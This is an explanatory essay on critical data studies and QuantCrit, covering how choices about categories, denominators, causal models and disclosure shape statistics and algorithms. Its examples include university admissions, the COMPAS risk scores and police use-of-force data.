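# Critical data studies, QuantCrit and the assumptions built into algorithms, platforms and their intended audiences

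## What critical data studies and QuantCrit are

Critical data studies and QuantCrit are two approaches to research on data and statistics. Scholars in both fields study the choices people make before a number, a database or an algorithm exists, and how those choices affect the result. In British figures on university entry, for example, White and ethnic minority students appear to have roughly equal chances of entering the Russell Group, a set of elite research-intensive universities, when analysts put all the minorities into one group. Gillborn, Warmington and Demack (2017), in *QuantCrit*, split that group up and found that White British students were almost five times more likely than Black Caribbean students to get in. National newspapers had reported that White British pupils were the least likely to go to university, a comparison that counted every university alike. The figures differ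 because analysts made different decisions about whom to group together and which universities to count, not because any of them contains an arithmetical mistake. A reader who sees only one of the figures cannot tell that anyone made such a decision.

Critical data studies treats data as products of social, technical and political choices, and studies those choices and their effects. QuantCrit, short for quantitative critical race theory, is a set of principles for producing and reading statistics that starts from the premise that racism shapes both society and its numbers. Critical data studies covers a much wider range of subjects, from social media posts to the sensors on farm machinery, while QuantCrit deals with statistics about people, mostly pupils and students. The most common technique in the QuantCrit literature is disaggregation, which means breaking a broad category into smaller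 ones, as Gillborn and his co-authors did.

### From big data to critical data studies

Both fields developed partly in response to the same magazine article. In 2008 Chris Anderson, the editor-in-chief of *Wired*, wrote that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves" and that researchers could do without theories of human behaviour. danah boyd and Kate Crawford, two social scientists at Microsoft Research, thought this was plainly wrong. They presented their objections in *Six Provocations for Big Data* (2011) at an Oxford Internet Institute symposium, then published a journal article, *Critical Questions for Big Data* (2012). Their six points were that big data changes what counts as knowledge, claims to objectivity mislead, a larger data set is not always better, data lose meaning out of context, public access to data does not settle the ethics of using them, and unequal access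 divides researchers into rich and poor.

Their best example is Twitter. News reports presented studies of tweets as studies of millions of "people", yet one person may run several accounts, several people may share one, and some accounts are automated. Twitter had also reported that 40 percent of its active users signed in only to read. Few researchers could obtain the full stream of public tweets. Most worked with roughly a tenth or a hundredth of it and could not find out how the company had drawn the sample. These details describe Twitter in 2012, but the point about sampling does not depend on them. However large a dataset is, nobody can say whom it represents without knowing how it was collected.

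Such criticism had no common name until 2014. The geographers Craig Dalton and Jim Thatcher proposed one at a conference that April, and in May they set out seven provocations of their own in a post on the Society and Space site, *What does a critical data studies look like and why do we care*. They complained that existing critiques were disconnected, and that many critics asked only whether big data predicted well, which accepts its terms. Dalton and Thatcher wanted to know who controls data, who profits, and what a record leaves out. For example, three people may "like" the same Facebook status, one out of strong agreement, one out of sardonic recognition and one out of pity, but the database holds three identical likes. They still wanted scholars to use big data, but to combine it with interviews and fieldwork, and to use it for "counter-data", modelled on the maps that indigenous groups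 and social movements have drawn to contest official ones.

The field got its main concept, the data assemblage, within weeks. Kitchin and Lauriault (2014) proposed it as an object of study in *Towards Critical Data Studies*, a July working paper that took up Dalton and Thatcher's provocations. A data assemblage is the whole arrangement of people, rules, money, tools and ideas that produces a body of data. Kitchin and Lauriault's later book chapter, *Toward Critical Data Studies*, has a table that divides it into eleven parts, including systems of thought, finance, law, infrastructure, working practices, places and markets. Their worked example is a census. Many interested parties negotiate the questions, politicians dispute the cost, laws govern its administration and reporting, a large workforce carries it out, and the results feed secondary markets.

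Kitchin and Lauriault add the looping effect, a process they take from the philosopher Ian Hacking. Experts put people into a class, institutions organise themselves around it, and in time some of those people come to identify with it, so the classification helps to produce what it describes. People also resist, as when campaigners in New Zealand pressed for "New Zealander" as an ethnicity in place of "New Zealand European", and when Germans boycotted censuses in the 1980s. The data assemblage is a very broad concept. It gives researchers a list of places to look, but they must still show which part of the assemblage affected the data in a given case.

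By 2016 the field had produced enough work for a special theme of the journal *Big Data & Society*. Iliadis and Russo's introduction, *Critical data studies*, made data assemblages the field's subject and set three tasks: to identify social problems that involve data, to design critical frameworks for them, and to apply solutions that increase people's data literacy. The cases ranged from the ownership of farm data to crisis data after the earthquakes in Haiti and Nepal, and included a comparison of four datasets on homicides involving police officers in Los Angeles. Iliadis and Russo conceded that the field risked being too broad and that its name might offend researchers who consider all research critical.

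Rob Kitchin's dictionary of the field, *Critical Data Studies* (2025), defines 413 terms. He counts thousands of papers and dozens of books that focus mainly on data, and writes that most of this work is qualitative and many of its concepts are at an early stage. In his entry on algorithms, he treats them as a proper subject of the field and says researchers can study them by reading the source code where possible, feeding dummy data to a closed system to reconstruct its behaviour, interviewing programmers, and observing a coding team at work.

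### From critical race theory to QuantCrit

Critical race theory began among American legal scholars of colour in the 1970s and 1980s. Its adherents regard race as a social construct with real consequences, and racism as an ordinary feature of society rather than a series of exceptional acts. When the theory spread to education research, researchers mainly used interviews, personal testimony and theoretical argument. Quantitative researchers took up critical questions partly independently of this work. In 2007 Frances Stage edited an issue of *New Directions for Institutional Research* on critical quantitative work in higher education, in which contributors applied standard statistical methods to such questions. Around the same time, Earnestyne Sullivan and colleagues coined "CritQuant" for policy analysis that drew on two tenets of critical race theory. In 2013 Alejandro Covarrubias and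 Verónica Vélez published a framework for studying how racism combines with other forms of disadvantage in numerical data.

Gillborn, Warmington and Demack turned Sullivan's label round. Their article appeared online in 2017 and in print in a 2018 special issue of the journal *Race Ethnicity and Education*, which launched QuantCrit as a shared project. Every paper in the issue carried some form of positionality statement, in which researchers describe their own social position and how it may affect their work. These are common in qualitative research and rare in statistics. Gillborn and colleagues describe QuantCrit as a toolkit and say that it is not a new theory. It has five principles:

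1. The centrality of racism: racism is a deep and changing feature of society, and statistics do not capture it automatically.
2. Numbers are not neutral: people often gather and analyse data in ways that reflect the interests and assumptions of White elites.
3. Categories are neither natural nor given: people make the groups in an analysis, and an unequal outcome by race probably points to racism rather than to a defect in the group.
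4. Voice and insight: data cannot speak for itself, so its interpreters should draw on the experience of marginalised people.
5. Social justice: statistics have no inherent value, and researchers should use them in the pursuit of equity.

Some of these are claims about how people make statistics, and others are commitments about what researchers ought to do, so evidence applies to them differently.

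Use of the term QuantCrit grew quickly. Castillo and Gillborn (2023), in *How to "QuantCrit"*, found it in four published sources from before the special issue and in more than 160 between 2017 and early 2021. Their paper is a practical guide for people who produce research and people who read it. It advises readers to ask, for instance, who funded a study, who is missing from the sample, and whether the people in a category would recognise themselves in it. The first book on QuantCrit, Castillo and Strunk's *How to QuantCrit*, followed in 2025. It opens with the eugenics of Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who devised several of the methods that students still learn first. Similar labels have also multiplied, and Tabron and Thomas devoted part of a literature review to whether QuantCrit, "quantitative criticalism" and "critical quantitative inquiry" are different approaches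 or just different names.

### Where researchers have applied it

Most QuantCrit work is about education, including access to university, degree results, exclusion from school and test scores. Castillo and Gillborn also point to applications in the study of writing and in medicine, where they cite a review of racial disparities in breast cancer and genomics. *Leveraging QuantCrit to expose and challenge systemic racism* (2025), published in *Educational Psychologist*, applies the five principles to educational psychology. Routledge's book series *Justice by the Numbers* (2025) is for scholars in sociology, public health and law as well as education.

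Very little of this literature deals directly with machine learning. The founding article comes closest. It has a section on big data and begins with two computer programs, one that screened applicants to a London medical school in the 1980s and one that American courts use to predict reoffending. But it uses these algorithms as illustrations, and its principles are about statistics. The examples in Castillo and Gillborn's guide are surveys, averages and regression models, which estimate how an outcome varies with several factors. Castillo and Strunk write for people who handle educational data.

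Gillborn and his co-authors assert that the lesson also applies to programs, since people write them and choose the models they run. That is a sensible reason to look for similar problems in machine learning, but finding where the problem lies in a particular system, and how large it is, requires studying that system.

### Six places where an assumption can sit

An embedded assumption is a choice about the world or its people that a system relies on but does not state. The examples in both literatures occur in six places.

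- The question. "Why are Black boys expelled at a higher rate?" directs attention to the boys. "Why do schools expel disproportionate numbers of Black boys?" directs it to the schools. Castillo and Gillborn use this pair to show how wording presumes where the cause lies.
- The data. A British survey of attitudes to inequality after covid-19 had more than 2,000 respondents, but a disproportionate number were White, so Castillo and Gillborn warn against generalising from it to the whole population.
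- The categories. In 2016, 67 percent of Asian 18- to 24-year-olds in the United States were enrolled in college. The figure was 78 percent for those of Chinese origin and 23 percent for those of Burmese origin.
- The model. England once judged schools by a measure that predicted each pupil's progress partly from ethnicity. Gillborn and colleagues object that it expected less of Black Caribbean pupils, and so treated their lower results as normal.
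- The platform. Twitter and Facebook offered poor tools for searching old posts, and boyd and Crawford observed that this steered researchers towards recent events.
- The audience. A report that gives a gain in reading as 0.12 standard deviations presumes readers with statistical training. Castillo and Gillborn would have researchers convert such results into days of learning for everyone else.

These problems overlap. A survey form with no box for ethnicity, for example, is a problem of both data and categories. Distinguishing them is still useful because they need different remedies. A larger sample won't fix a badly framed question, nor will a clearer report make up for a group missing from the data.

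### Basic terms

In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality found St George's Hospital Medical School guilty of discrimination because its applicant-screening program gave women and people with non-European names a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record.

If a school built such a program today with machine learning, its staff would collect several thousand past applications and let a procedure adjust the numbers inside a model until its outputs matched what had happened to those applicants, rather than write out all the scoring rules themselves. The past applications are the training data, and the answer attached to each one, in this case whether the school offered an interview, is the label. The school wants to know who will make a good doctor, but no application records that, so it uses the interview decision as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what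 it cares about. If earlier staff turned away good candidates because of their names, the labels record those refusals as correct answers, and the model can learn to repeat them even though nobody wrote a rule about names.

Transparency means making information about a system available to people outside the team that built it. For example, the school might publish the list of inputs or the share of women the program recommends for interview. Interpretability is how well a person can understand how a model produces its outputs. The word also covers methods for making this understanding possible. An explanation is an account of an output given to a particular person, such as a note telling an applicant that her chemistry grade lowered her score.

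One of these can exist without the others. The school could publish every number inside a large model without helping its readers understand it. Its engineers could also understand the model well but publish nothing. A clear explanation can still describe the model wrongly.

The intended audience, meaning the people a system, explanation or document is designed for, also matters a great deal. Admissions officers use the program. The applicant is an affected person, someone the system makes a decision about but who may never see it. An officer may want to know whether a score is reliable enough to act on, while a rejected applicant may want to know whether she has grounds to complain. A chart of the model's most important inputs could be very useful to the officer but no help to the applicant.

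## Arguments that data, categories and disclosure are not neutral

Much of the case for critical data studies and QuantCrit rests on argument rather than measurement. Scholars in these fields hold that numbers reflect the assumptions of the people who produce them, that a statistical model cannot vary a person's race alone, and that publishing the details of a system does not make its owner accountable. Each claim has an easily defended version and one that goes too far, and writing out the premises helps to tell them apart.

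### Numbers and the choices behind them

The argument about numbers runs as follows:

1. Nobody can produce a statistic without choosing what to ask, whom to count, how to group them and how to calculate the result.
2. Different choices, each of them defensible, can give different results.
3. People make these choices partly on the basis of what they already assume.
4. Therefore a statistic carries some of the assumptions of the people who produced it.

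The first two premises are hard to deny, since analysts who choose different models for the same data can reach different answers. The third needs some care, because the assumption need not be a belief about any group of people. *Critique and Contribute* (Neff, Tanweer and colleagues, 2017) describes researchers who wanted to use a transit agency's payment records to find out how fairly it served different communities. The records came from prepaid cards, so they left out riders who paid in cash, and the team realised that these riders might more often have low incomes. Agency staff need not have had any opinion about poor riders for this bias to arise, since it came from using records built for collecting fares to count the public.

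Some choices about data are better than others for answering a given question. The fact that human choices shape data therefore does not show that no statistic is more objective than any other, as some readers conclude. One of the scientists Neff and her co-authors observed was an oceanographer who had combined measurements from dozens of expeditions and found a sudden jump in her results. She traced it to a single cruise and tracked down a researcher who had been on board, who told her that the crew had changed the sensitivity of an instrument. Nobody had thought the change worth recording. Human choices shaped the data both before and after she corrected for it, but the corrected figures were plainly better.

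QuantCrit authors need only the modest conclusion. They could not consistently accept the strong one, because if no result were better than any other, Gillborn and his co-authors would have no grounds for preferring their breakdown of university entry to the newspapers' comparison. Van Dusen and Nissen (2021), in *Tenets of QuantCrit*, write that all data and methods introduce biases, which researchers should minimise and discuss. That advice makes sense only if some results are less biased than others. *Challenging Data Aggregation Practices* (2025), a study of Asian students in introductory physics courses, also states the principle modestly, saying that numbers reflect human choices influenced by social biases and dominant norms.

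Van Dusen and Nissen illustrate the point with the p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one in the data if there were really no difference. Many researchers treat a p-value above 0.05 as a finding of "no difference". Suppose a physics course has 500 White men and 20 Black women, and the men score 0.3 standard deviations higher on average. The standard error of that gap is the square root of 1/500 + 1/20, or about 0.23, which gives a p-value of about 0.19. A researcher following the usual rule reports no significant gap, and a careless reader concludes that the course treats everyone equally. Van Dusen and Nissen would instead report a confidence interval, which here runs from about −0.15 to 0.75 standard deviations, so the data are compatible with both no gap and a very large one. An analyst could calculate the interval from the gap and the p-value, so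 it adds no information, but it makes the mistake much harder to make.

The argument does not establish whose assumptions a statistic carries. QuantCrit's second principle is that they are often those of White elites. This is a generalisation about how people have made statistics, and it needs evidence case by case. The premises alone give no reason to expect the assumptions in a particular dataset to favour one group, or to make a large or small difference.

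People who defend statistics as objective usually mean that the analyst followed stated rules, that someone else can repeat the calculation, and that the answer does not depend on who does it. Statistics can have these virtues even though people chose the rules, and the virtues are worth having, but they do not settle whether anyone should make the calculation. *Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022), a survey of critiques of fairness research in machine learning, recounts how American credit-scoring companies in the 1970s appealed to statistical objectivity to try to prevent a law that would have banned their scores. When civil rights and feminist activists objected to the way insurers sorted customers by risk, the industry presented fairness as a technical and apolitical matter. The argument then shifted from whether insurers should sort people this way to whether their predictions were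 accurate.

Researchers also disagree about reflexivity as a remedy. Reflexivity is the practice of examining how one's own position and values affect one's research, as the positionality statements in QuantCrit papers do. *QUINTA* (2025), a proposal for reflexive work with data, reports doubts about whether reflexivity suits quantitative research, along with warnings of narcissism and self-righteousness. It answers that quantitative researchers also bring values to their measures, techniques and interpretations. That is true, but a positionality statement only suggests where to look for an assumption. To find out whether the assumption changed the result, researchers have to repeat the analysis without it.

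### What "the effect of race" means

Race is an especially difficult category because analysts often do not know what their racial labels refer to. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program American courts use to predict reoffending, disproportionately mislabeled Black defendants as high-risk. Their data became a standard test case in algorithmic fairness, the field that measures and tries to reduce unequal treatment by computer programs. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) asked where the racial labels had come from. The records belonged to the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, which used something close to the census categories but treated "Hispanic" as a race. One of the journalists told them he did not know how the county had classified people. Some police forces ask the person, while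 others copy state records or let an officer decide by looking. The same person's recorded race can differ between records even within one jurisdiction.

The source of a race label determines what a comparison can detect. If officers treat people worse because they look Black, an analyst needs to know how officers saw them. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) point out in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* that data on how people describe themselves may miss some of this discrimination. They list several things that "race" can mean in a dataset, including the race a person identifies with, the box they tick on a form, the race others take them to be, and the race they believe others take them to be.

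Hanna and her co-authors also object, more fundamentally, that fairness researchers treat race as a fixed attribute of a person, when it is better understood as a relation between people and institutions that has changed over time. They do not conclude that researchers should stop measuring race. They reject a proposal by Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes to replace racial labels with "race-like" categories that an algorithm would derive from patterns such as residential segregation. People do sort one another by race, they argue, and a measure built on segregation may not suit schools or courts. They also expect people would read the new categories as races anyway, as customers of genetic testing companies do with estimates of ancestry.

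If race is a relation of this kind, it is unclear what it would mean to change only a person's race. Yet a common test for discrimination asks exactly that. Phenomenal World (2019) discusses a court ruling in which the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way "had the employee been of a different race" and everything else had been equal. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causal diagrams, cites this ruling in support of his account of discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that the test misdescribes sex and race. Their argument comes to this:

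1. A causal model can show the effect of sex on some outcome only if one could change one relationship in the model and leave all the others as they were.
2. Sex, as a social category, consists partly of relationships that the model treats as its effects, such as which subjects people expect women to study.
3. So to change those relationships is to change what the category is.
4. Therefore the model does not show the effect of sex as it exists in our society.

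Statisticians call the condition in the first premise modularity. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann explain it with a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university accepted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female ones. The gap arose because women applied more often to departments with fewer places per applicant, and it vanished within departments. In Pearl's diagram, sex affects the choice of department, and both sex and department affect admission. The equations D = f(S) and A = g(S, D) express this, where S is sex, D is department and A is admission.

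Modularity allows an analyst to alter one equation without changing the other. The analyst finds the "controlled direct effect" of sex in mathematics by setting everyone's department to mathematics and comparing g(male, mathematics) with g(female, mathematics). The analyst finds the "natural direct effect" by leaving women in the departments they would have chosen and changing only the sex that the admissions committee sees, comparing g(male, f(female)) with g(female, f(female)). Both calculations assume that "female" and "mathematics" would mean the same thing in a world where women and men chose mathematics equally often. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny this, arguing that part of being a woman in our society is that people do not expect you to choose mathematics.

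Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that individual exceptions, such as the many women who study mathematics, are no evidence that a society could change the general pattern of who studies it and keep the category of women the same. They compare this to Catholicism. Some Catholics reject papal infallibility and never go to Mass, but the Pope and the Mass are still part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. If every Catholic gave up Sunday Mass for Saturday services at a synagogue, it would be odd to go on calculating the effects of being Catholic as though the category had not changed.

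They also ask why anybody worries about sex discrimination. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them would be acting irrationally and unfairly, but discrimination law does not exist to prevent this sort of wrong, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. If people with attached earlobes also grew up hearing that they were unsuited to mathematics, the same rejection would be a different kind of act. So a causal analyst who strips away such social connections to isolate a "direct effect" removes what makes the effect matter.

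I find it useful to separate two things here, which is easier with the argument laid out.

 

An estimate of how a committee responds to identical files with different names can be sound. But it cannot by itself show whether the response is discrimination in the morally serious sense, or capture all the ways that being a woman or being Black affects an applicant's chances.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) reviews some attempts by philosophers and social scientists to defend causal models against the objection. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow treat race as a bundle of components and study one at a time, while Naftali Weinberger studies signals of race, such as a name. The paper argues that such replies are inadequate because they replace race with something else. It instead treats race as a higher-level description of lower-level attributes and has the researcher state how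 the two levels correspond.

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that holding everything else equal when defining an effect of race is a choice, though researchers assume it is required. He imagines a prosecutor who reads an arrest file and decides whether to bring charges. The decision is y(r, v), where r is the arrestee's race as given in the file and v is the other features in it, such as the place of arrest. An effect of race compares y(Black, v) with y(White, v′), and mathematically v and v′ can differ. The "all-else-equal effect" uses the same distribution of features for both races, while the "all-else-within-race effect" uses each race's own distribution of features in society.

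The all-else-equal effect and the within-race effect can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the prosecutor charges 60 percent of people arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, and 30 percent of those arrested on the wealthy Upper East Side, regardless of race. Suppose also that 80 percent of the Black arrestees and 20 percent of the White ones were arrested in Brownsville, and the rest on the Upper East Side. The all-else-equal effect is zero. But 54 percent of Black arrestees and 36 percent of White arrestees are charged, so the within-race effect is 18 percentage points.

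Leavitt found the same kind of divergence when he reanalysed a real experiment on a Spanish-language campaign to see whether Hispanic voters favour Hispanic candidates. The within-race effect showed a preference, but he could not distinguish the all-else-equal effect from zero. Both are causal estimates from the same randomised data. His result undermines the claim that causal models cannot represent race as a social category, but it supports the complaint that "the effect of race" is ambiguous. It also leaves a moral question open, since some people would say that the imaginary prosecutor discriminates by neighbourhood and not by race, while Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would question whether anyone can separate the two.

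### Seeing a system and being able to govern it

The argument about disclosure is simpler:

1. Disclosure makes an owner accountable only if somebody understands the information, notices what is wrong and can make the owner respond.
2. Disclosure does not itself supply such a person.
3. Therefore disclosure alone does not make an owner accountable.

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* is the best-known argument that disclosure is not neutral. They observe that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it, and they set out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. For instance, disclosure may have no connection to power, so that nobody has to act on it. It can harm people whose information it exposes. An organisation can also bury an important fact under many trivial ones, and a description soon goes out of date if engineers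 keep changing the system.

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of opacity that may keep people from knowing how an algorithm works. A company may keep its system secret, the code may be open but unreadable to most people, or the model may be so large and complex that even a specialist with full access cannot follow how it turns inputs into outputs. Publishing the code addresses only the secrecy. Better education, or an expert acting for the public, would help with unreadable code but would not make a very complex model simpler.

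Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, add that understanding is not enough without a critical audience, meaning readers with the skill, access and standing to question what an organisation discloses and demand a response. They draw on fieldwork covering eight cases of algorithmic models in government and industry, including the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions that anyone could inspect. Its developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation, and felt that opening the model had made people less inclined to dispute its results. Nobody compared the Calculator with a similar closed model, but the developers' impression suggests a plausible way openness could reduce scrutiny.

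Expert review has its own weaknesses. The United States Congressional Budget Office reviewed Pensim2, a British pension model, and was well qualified because it used the same kind of simulation itself. Kemper and Kolkman suggest that, for the same reason, it was unlikely to question whether that kind of simulation was the right choice. Even the model's developers did not fully understand it. One could explain how the spreadsheets applied certain parameters but had "no idea" how anyone had arrived at them.

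Kemper and Kolkman argue that algorithms cannot be held accountable without a critical audience. Put that way, the claim is nearly true by definition, since somebody has to hold them accountable. The more interesting claim is that such audiences are scarce, and that organisations seldom gain one merely by publishing. Disclosure clearly mattered in the COMPAS case, where journalists obtained the sheriff's records through a public records request and their analysis set off years of argument among the company, reporters and academics. But this unusually large and skilled audience mostly argued about error rates and took the racial labels for granted.

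An explanation that covers only the model can encourage that kind of blind spot. Weinberg's survey cites Rodrigo Ochigame and colleagues, who criticize researchers for thinking of interpretability as listing the steps an algorithm takes. For a risk score, such a list omits the theory of crime behind it. The list may also omit that the training data record arrests and convictions, which are a proxy for crimes, so a reader could follow every step without learning what the score measures.

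### Objections to QuantCrit's principles

The most serious objection to QuantCrit is that its adherents decide on the cause of inequities before they look at the data. Van Dusen and Nissen's first tenet is that structural racism and sexism are facts, so they write that researchers "don't have to speculate about the causes" of inequities and can concentrate on mechanisms and effects. They also say that researchers should call a difference between groups an impact of racism or sexism and avoid the phrase "race gap".

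A researcher might predict test scores using a regression with three terms: whether a student is Black, whether she is a woman, and whether she is both. The last, an interaction term, allows Black women's results to differ from what one would get by adding the other two together. Including it is sensible, and Van Dusen and Nissen recommend it, but its coefficient is a difference between averages. A researcher who calls it an impact of racism and sexism is making a causal claim that the regression has not tested. If the researcher would make the same claim whatever the size of the coefficient, no result could count against it.

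QuantCrit authors have a good reply to part of this. Everyone reads a table with background beliefs, and a reader who sees a gap with no explanation may well assume that the students are at fault. Historical evidence of racism in education is also abundant, so it would be strange to begin each study as though the question were entirely open. This justifies treating racism as a likely cause, which is all that Gillborn and his co-authors ask for when they write that an unequal outcome "probably" points to it, but attributing a particular gap to racism requires further evidence. For example, simply citing racism does not explain why young Americans of Chinese origin were so much more likely than those of Burmese origin to be enrolled in college. Immigration policy might explain much of that difference, and racism may have shaped the policy, but a researcher would have to show both.

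Blissett, Wang and colleagues, sympathetic critics from inside the field, make a related complaint in *Communicating Racial Theory in Effectiveness Work*. They repeat a question that Nolan Cabrera asked in 2018: where is the racial theory? By this they mean an explanation of how race comes to affect an outcome, through school organisation, psychology or the history of a policy. They reviewed studies of whether educational programmes work, many of which include race as a control variable, and found that researchers very rarely explained why they included it. Without an explanation, readers can assume that races are naturally different.

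Blissett and colleagues argue that researchers can use racial categories to track and repair the effects of racism without claiming that the categories are natural, just as a school desegregation plan has to identify pupils by race. Some people disagree, and think that any use of the categories in statistics suggests they are natural. Blissett and colleagues also demand that researchers state a mechanism, which partly answers the objection about causes. The claim that racism lowers mathematics scores is difficult to test, but a study could test whether teachers recommend Black pupils for advanced mathematics less often than White pupils with the same marks, and whether this lowers their later scores.

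Davis and Saunders (2022), in *Critical Quantitative Research*, are more pessimistic. They argue that quantitative researchers who call themselves critical tend to reproduce the conventions they set out to challenge. Although their subtitle includes the phrase "foreclosing criticality", they expressly decline to say whether quantitative work can be critical, because they think research becomes critical through its circumstances and effects, not its methods. They trace this tendency through three influential papers on higher education. Frances Stage conceded that the approach used much the same methods as conventional research and differed mainly in its questions. Cecilia Rios-Aguilar asked researchers to reflect on their methods, but largely in terms of statistical significance and effect sizes. E. Hernández wanted researchers to master the rules of good research and win recognition for the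 approach.

This is thin evidence about the field, since three papers about how to do such research are not a sample of the research itself. Davis and Saunders also counted 188 education dissertations since 2007 that used the phrase "critical quantitative", against seven in the previous decade, but they did not assess what those dissertations achieved. They offer no worked alternative and admit that they do not know how to be critical quantitative researchers themselves. Their argument also has an awkward consequence, because researchers who gave up shared standards would find it harder to correct misleading claims. Gillborn and his co-authors relied on such standards to show that a newspaper comparison was misleading.

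### Critics and practising data scientists

Another complaint is that critics attack an unreflective data scientist who hardly exists. Neff and her co-authors tested this by watching people work. Two of them spent more than two years inside an American academic data science programme, producing 100 interviews and about 2,450 pages of notes. The others spent over 313 hours observing energy modellers, who predict how much power a planned building will use. In these settings they saw "little evidence of the unreflexive data scientist". The energy modellers, for instance, openly described guesswork as part of their expertise, and a team designing a hospital debated at length what the hospital's owners wanted from the model.

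One team was building a route planner for people who use wheelchairs and wanted to use OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit. The map recorded pavements only as attributes of streets, so a program could not plot a route along them. To change the standard for recording pavements, the team interviewed wheelchair users, read through years of old discussions, and sought advice from the volunteers who maintained the map. They found that some wheelchair users worried about dropped kerbs and others did not, and that the team had forgotten about people with impaired vision. They knew that any standard they proposed would favour some people's needs over others'.

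This is good evidence that some data scientists already think much as their critics do, but it does not show how common they are. Neff and colleagues say that the map team was probably more thoughtful than most, and that all their subjects worked with considerable freedom and mostly far from commercial pressure. They add that an organisation full of conscientious people can still make bad decisions. The practical lesson for critics is to find out who made a choice and under what constraints before blaming it on carelessness. The transit researchers knew that their data left out riders who paid in cash, but they did not know how well the remaining riders represented the city.

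### Whether to collect data on race

Most methods for checking whether a program is fair compare its results for different groups, so they require data on who belongs to which group. A medical school cannot find out whether its screening program rejects too many women unless it knows which applicants are women. Removing race or sex from the inputs does not ensure that a program is fair, because it can pick up the same patterns from other information. During the covid-19 pandemic, American state and local authorities often failed to record patients' race, which for a time largely hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were.

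Organisations often lack the data they need to detect discrimination. European privacy law restricts its collection, and many companies' lawyers advise against asking for it. A company that discovers discrimination may also become liable if it has no plan to correct it. As a result, Andrus and Villeneuve write, a company usually releases a system, individuals report a scandal, and the company hastily repairs it.

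Andrus and Villeneuve nevertheless argue that more data is not always the answer, because collecting it can harm the people it describes. Some harms affect individuals. Officials can use information about origin or immigration status to detain and deport people. Data gathered for one purpose can also be used for another. For example, the American government developed a tool called PATTERN in 2019 to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and guide their rehabilitation, but in March 2020 the Bureau of Prisons was told to use it in deciding whom to send home during the pandemic. Other harms affect whole groups. Communities already under heavy surveillance may face more of it in the name of fairness, and forms with too few categories can leave some of their members out of the data.

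The choice of collection method also involves trade-offs. Asking people directly produces the most accurate labels and gives them the most control, but many will not answer. Having staff label people from photographs or documents fills the gaps but is less accurate. The cheapest method is to guess. A common American technique estimates race from a person's surname and postal code, using the broad categories of the census, so it cannot distinguish people of Chinese origin from those of Burmese origin. An organisation that relied on it could pass a fairness check while treating a group within one of those categories badly.

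The two sides partly agree. Andrus and Villeneuve do not want to abolish demographic data, and Hanna and her co-authors explicitly want race measured. They ask the people who collect it to decide beforehand which kind of unequal treatment they are looking for and choose the label to match. Perceived race fits concerns about how officials see people, while self-described identity fits concerns about whether a service recognises them. For some questions, a small sample or interviews may be enough, without recording everyone's race. Andrus and Villeneuve would also have organisations tell people what the data are for, report back later on how they were used, and ask whether they still consent. Meeting those conditions takes money and time, and a company with no intention of changing its system has little reason to do so. In that case, the people in the data bear the risks of collection without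 benefiting from it.

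## Statistical reanalysis and the effect of modelling choices

An analyst with good data on race still has to decide what to divide by, whom to group together, what to hold constant and which group to compare the others with. Reanalysis, which means running new calculations on existing data, can show how much each decision affects the results, because the people and events behind the numbers stay the same.

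### The denominator

Suppose a town has two groups of residents, and its police record these figures in one year:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stops | 100 | 300 |
| Uses of force | 10 | 30 |
| Uses of force per 100 stops | 10 | 10 |
| Uses of force per 100 residents | 1 | 3 |

Officers use force equally often per stop in both groups, but three times as often per resident in group B as in the other group. Both calculations are correct. The rate per stop covers only what happens after a stop, so it leaves out any bias in whom officers stop. The rate per resident reflects that bias, but also any real difference between the groups in how often people do something that justifies a stop.

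Equal rates of force per stop do not show that officers treat the people they stop equally. Suppose officers make 100 stops in group A, all for serious suspicions, and 300 in group B, 100 for serious suspicions and 200 for trivial reasons. They use force in 10 of the stops in group A, and in 20 of the serious stops and 10 of the trivial ones in group B. The overall rate is 10% for both groups, but in serious stops officers used force on group B twice as often as on group A.

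This problem recurs in research on American police shootings. In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Differences in Police Use of Force*, Fryer (2016) wanted to compare shootings with incidents in which officers might have fired but did not. His team read and coded a random sample of Houston arrests for offences such as resisting arrest and assaulting an officer. After he adjusted for the circumstances, officers were 27.4 percent less likely to shoot at Black suspects than at suspects who were neither Black nor Hispanic, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference.

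Castillo and Gillborn object that Fryer's denominator was everyone the police had stopped, but his Houston result used a narrower one, arrests on particular charges. Fryer acknowledges that officers may charge a Black suspect with resisting arrest for behaviour that would bring a White suspect a lesser charge. Such charges would bring more Black suspects who posed little threat into the denominator and make shootings of Black suspects look rarer.

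In a follow-up, *Reconciling Results on Racial Differences in Police Shootings*, Fryer (2018) calculated the same simple statistics from five datasets, including his own. In his data, police shot unarmed Black people at 5.99 times the rate for unarmed White people, relative to population. The other datasets gave ratios between 3.21 and 6.20. These ratios differ from the Houston estimate in more than the denominator, because the Houston estimate includes armed suspects. Still, Fryer concluded that researchers disagreed mainly because of their designs, not their data.

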